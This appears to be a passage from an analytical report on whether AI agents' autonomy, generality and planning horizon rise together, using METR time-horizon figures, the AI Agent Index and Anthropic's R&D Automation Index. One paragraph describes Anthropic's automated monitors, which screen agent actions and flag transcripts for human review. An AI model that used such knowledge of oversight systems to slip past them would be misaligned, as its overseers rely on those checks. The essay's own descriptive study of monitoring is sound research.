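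Testing whether autonomy, generality and planning horizon go together requires grading many products on one scale. Each provider sees only its own customers and has chosen its own measures. Anthropic uses a score from 1 to 10, Perplexity counts minutes of machine work, and OpenAI estimates hours of human work. Combining the published results would therefore mix differences between agents with differences between measures. The providers could avoid this by using their own logs to answer the same written questions and publishing the results for each product, without sharing transcripts.

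## Have the three properties risen together over time, and what would that prove?

AI agents can complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023, and they probably handle more kinds of task with less supervision. But even if all three properties have risen, the more autonomous agents on sale today may not be the more general ones. Two properties that both rise over time can look correlated in data pooled from several years, even if they are unrelated within any single year.

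Suppose a researcher grades four agents from 2023 and four from 2026.

| Year | Autonomy and generality grades of the four agents |
|---|---|
| 2023 | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) |
| 2026 | (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) |

Within each year, one pair of agents agrees, one disagrees and four tie, so Kendall's coefficient is 0. Every 2026 agent has higher grades than every 2023 agent on both properties, so pooling the two years adds 16 agreeing pairs. The total is then 18 agreeing pairs, two disagreeing and eight tied, which gives a coefficient of 16/28, or 0.57, all of it due to the change between 2023 and 2026.

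The trend still matters for Aguirre's argument, which is about systems that are high on everything. In the example, no agent from 2023 reaches grade 3 on both properties and every agent from 2026 does, although the correlation is zero in both years. But a developer who wants to limit an agent's autonomy without reducing its generality needs to know how the two are related among agents from the same date.

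### Planning horizon since 2023

The best evidence of a trend is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks, up from 170, and raised the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The table adds two later models, with figures from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

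| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
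| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

METR's horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The exact pace depends on the tasks used, and with the older set the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. But the horizon rose from a few minutes to many hours, and no plausible change of tasks would turn that rise into a fall.

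By spring 2026 the models were nearly too capable for the test to measure, and METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new round added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

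METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they are hardly separate evidence from the 50% horizons. METR fits a two-parameter curve to each model's results, so the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons all come from the same two numbers. On its software tasks, each doubling of task length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means cutting the odds of failure to a quarter, which takes about 2.3 halvings of task length. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

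Horizons in real work seem to be much shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the best models of 1 September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

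The gap depends partly on the choice of 80%. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. On METR's typical curve, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 50% horizon of an hour and would complete about 28% of three-hour tasks. The success rate therefore seems to fall more slowly with task length in OpenAI's real work than on METR's tests.

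One possible reason, which Naam discusses as an objection to his argument, is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon.

### Has generality risen too?

Neither edition of the AI Agent Index includes generality grades, so METR's results across domains are the nearest substitute. METR found horizons growing in every domain it examined in July 2025, from mathematics contests to self-driving. We could define an agent's generality as the number of domains in which its horizon exceeds one hour. Horizons were about 50 times shorter in computer use than in software, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the computer-use horizon would pass one hour about two years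 after the software horizon did, and generality by this definition would rise.

Under this definition, though, generality depends on horizon. Any improvement that lengthens horizons in every domain will push more domains past one hour, so the two will rise together whatever developers build.

If a general agent is instead defined as one that is about equally good at everything, generality could have fallen, because the horizons in different domains were diverging. METR, using a different method for driving, found that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year. At that rate it would grow 3.5-fold in three years, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold, so the ratio between them would increase by a factor of nearly 150.

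The results from late 2026 are also uneven. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models (inference). Agents clearly do more kinds of work than in 2023, but their planning horizon in their best domains has grown faster than the range of work they do well.

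### What supports the claim of rising autonomy?

The AI Agent Index website states that agent releases are accelerating, "with autonomy levels rising in parallel". As evidence, it says that developers released or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025, that browser agents are at L4 to L5, and that enterprise agents are at L1 or L2 during design but L3 to L5 once deployed.

None of these figures measures a change in autonomy over time. The first counts releases and updates, and the second describes a single date. The third compares two stages of the same agent, and a company could go through both in one day. The 2024 Index did not grade autonomy, so there is no baseline for the 2025 levels.

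Sorting the 30 agents by release date wouldn't show how the three properties changed over time, because Staufer and colleagues graded the products as they were at the end of 2025. They note that ChatGPT and Perplexity came out in 2022 and gained their agentic features later.

The claim is probably true of what users can buy. In 2022 ChatGPT was a plain chatbot. By the end of 2025 it offered a deep research mode at L3 to L5 but still had regular chat at L1, so the highest available level had risen and the lowest had not.

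### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

One company, Anthropic, has published a before-and-after measure. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic measures the first with its R&D Automation Index.

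*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest tier. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude grader then assigned a level from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, Claude completes most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

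By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work entirely alone. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

This is much better evidence of rising autonomy than a count of releases, because it covers one organisation and uses one scale. But the share above a cut-off can rise quickly when the average rises only slightly. If task levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, the share above a fixed cut-off goes from 1% to 26% when the average rises by about 0.8 of a level.

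The task list could also affect the trend. Anthropic drew it from July's work, which may include tasks that staff took on only because Claude could do them. A list drawn from February's work might give a lower figure for August.

The index also combines autonomy with generality. If each of the 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. That number could grow because staff supervise Claude less on familiar work, or because Claude becomes able to do new kinds of work. If a researcher measured autonomy by the index and generality by the number of categories Claude can handle, the two would rise together partly because both count the same categories.

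Anthropic's staff may also supervise less because software now does some of the supervising. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Anthropic chose to build these monitors, and a company with the same model but no monitors might reasonably keep more people involved. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development, which would be a change in policy rather than in what Claude can do.

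The trend is less clear outside the AI laboratories. The share of VentureBeat's respondents whose organisations allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes to live systems fell between July and August 2026. Much of the fall may be among organisations that only planned to allow such changes, but it doesn't suggest that companies loosen supervision every time models improve.

### Better models as a shared cause

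There is good reason to expect the three trends to share a cause. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that notices its own mistakes can work through a longer plan and needs less supervision. Better reasoning and tool use help with many kinds of task.

Capability scores and METR's horizon also began to rise faster in the same year. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score, and the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by about 40% that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding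 successful attempts.

But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America notes that it works less well for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can define success precisely or check it quickly. Reinforcement learning can therefore lengthen planning horizons faster in some domains than in others, which would explain why generality has lagged.

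Neither measure records what users let agents do, because a product that runs on a better model may still ask for approval at every step.

### Similar models, different autonomy

Agents with similar models can differ widely in autonomy, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Staufer and colleagues find that almost all the agents in the 2025 Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, yet their autonomy grades run from L1 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze uses only OpenAI models and reaches L5 when automatic triggers start it, while OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent is at L2 to L4. This suggests that design explains much of the difference between agents at a given time, but the two products also differ in other respects.

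Breeze selects its model automatically, so it may not use the same GPT version as ChatGPT Agent. That could matter, because METR's estimates of the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by a factor of about 60. But model quality could explain the grades only if Breeze, the more autonomous product, had the better model. OpenAI has little reason to give its own flagship agent a weaker model than the ones it sells to HubSpot, so model version probably doesn't explain the gap.

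ChatGPT Agent can act on websites across the internet, while HubSpot's Breeze works mainly with a company's internal databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's limits as a natural sandbox because they restrict its effects on the outside world. This makes it safer for HubSpot to let Breeze run unsupervised. The developers may therefore have chosen each agent's autonomy level partly because of its scope. Evidence that autonomy is a design decision is thus compatible with a strong correlation between autonomy and generality, which in this case would be negative.

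Two companies could use the same model and tools and still choose different approval rules because their customers differ. A business that sets up a Breeze agent decides in advance which events should trigger it and can test it on its own records. Someone who asks ChatGPT Agent to buy a present hasn't done this setup or testing, and is spending their own money.

Comparing modes of one product avoids all three problems, and Claude Code's modes cover L1 to L4 with the same model, tools and customers. We can also keep an agent's settings the same and change its model. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from several providers. A company that replaced GPT with Claude in one of these agents could keep every trigger and approval rule. The agent would then stay at the same level on the Feng scale, even if it made twice as many mistakes.

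The scale rates an agent's design, so a better model can't raise an agent from L3 to L4 unless someone changes its settings. It's unclear whether people change the settings when models improve. The 2025 Index doesn't settle this because its agents mostly ran on strong models from the same period, so differences in model quality could explain only a little of the variation among them.

Better models could account for most of the rise in autonomy since 2023 but almost none of the difference between Breeze and ChatGPT Agent. Similarly, better nutrition made people much taller over the twentieth century, but most differences in height among well-fed people of one generation are genetic.

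### Does a higher ceiling get used?

On one reading of this evidence, better models raise all three properties together. Developers give agents more freedom as they become more reliable, developers who don't lose out to competitors, and the old low-autonomy products disappear. On the other reading, better models raise only the maximum that is possible, and developers and users decide how much of it to use. On both readings, the most autonomous agents of 2026 should be more autonomous than those of 2023. The least autonomous agents should also become more autonomous on the first reading, but not necessarily on the second.

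So far, the products fit the ceiling better. ChatGPT kept its L1 chat when it added deep research, and Claude Code still asks for approval by default. OpenAI's research staff also seem to use the extra capability without handing over control. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The horizon of the work has lengthened a great deal, but people there still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

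Anthropic's index is the best evidence for the first reading. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months means staff used the new capability almost as soon as they had it. These staff may not be typical, since they build the model, know its weaknesses and have a strong reason to speed up their own work. But experienced Claude Code users let it approve its own actions more often than newcomers do, which suggests other people may move in the same direction with practice.

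The two readings also imply different correlations. In the example at the start of this section, the low grades disappeared between 2023 and 2026, and the pooled coefficient was 0.57. If the ceiling rises but the low grades remain, the pooled coefficient can be much lower. For example, it is 0.13 if 16 agents in 2023 are spread evenly over the four combinations of grades 1 and 2, and 16 agents in 2026 are spread evenly over all 16 combinations of grades 1 to 4. The correlation within each year is still zero.

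Even so, four of the 16 agents in 2026 have grade 3 or 4 on both properties, compared with none in 2023. These are the systems that worry Aguirre, and their share grows even though developers in this example can build any combination.
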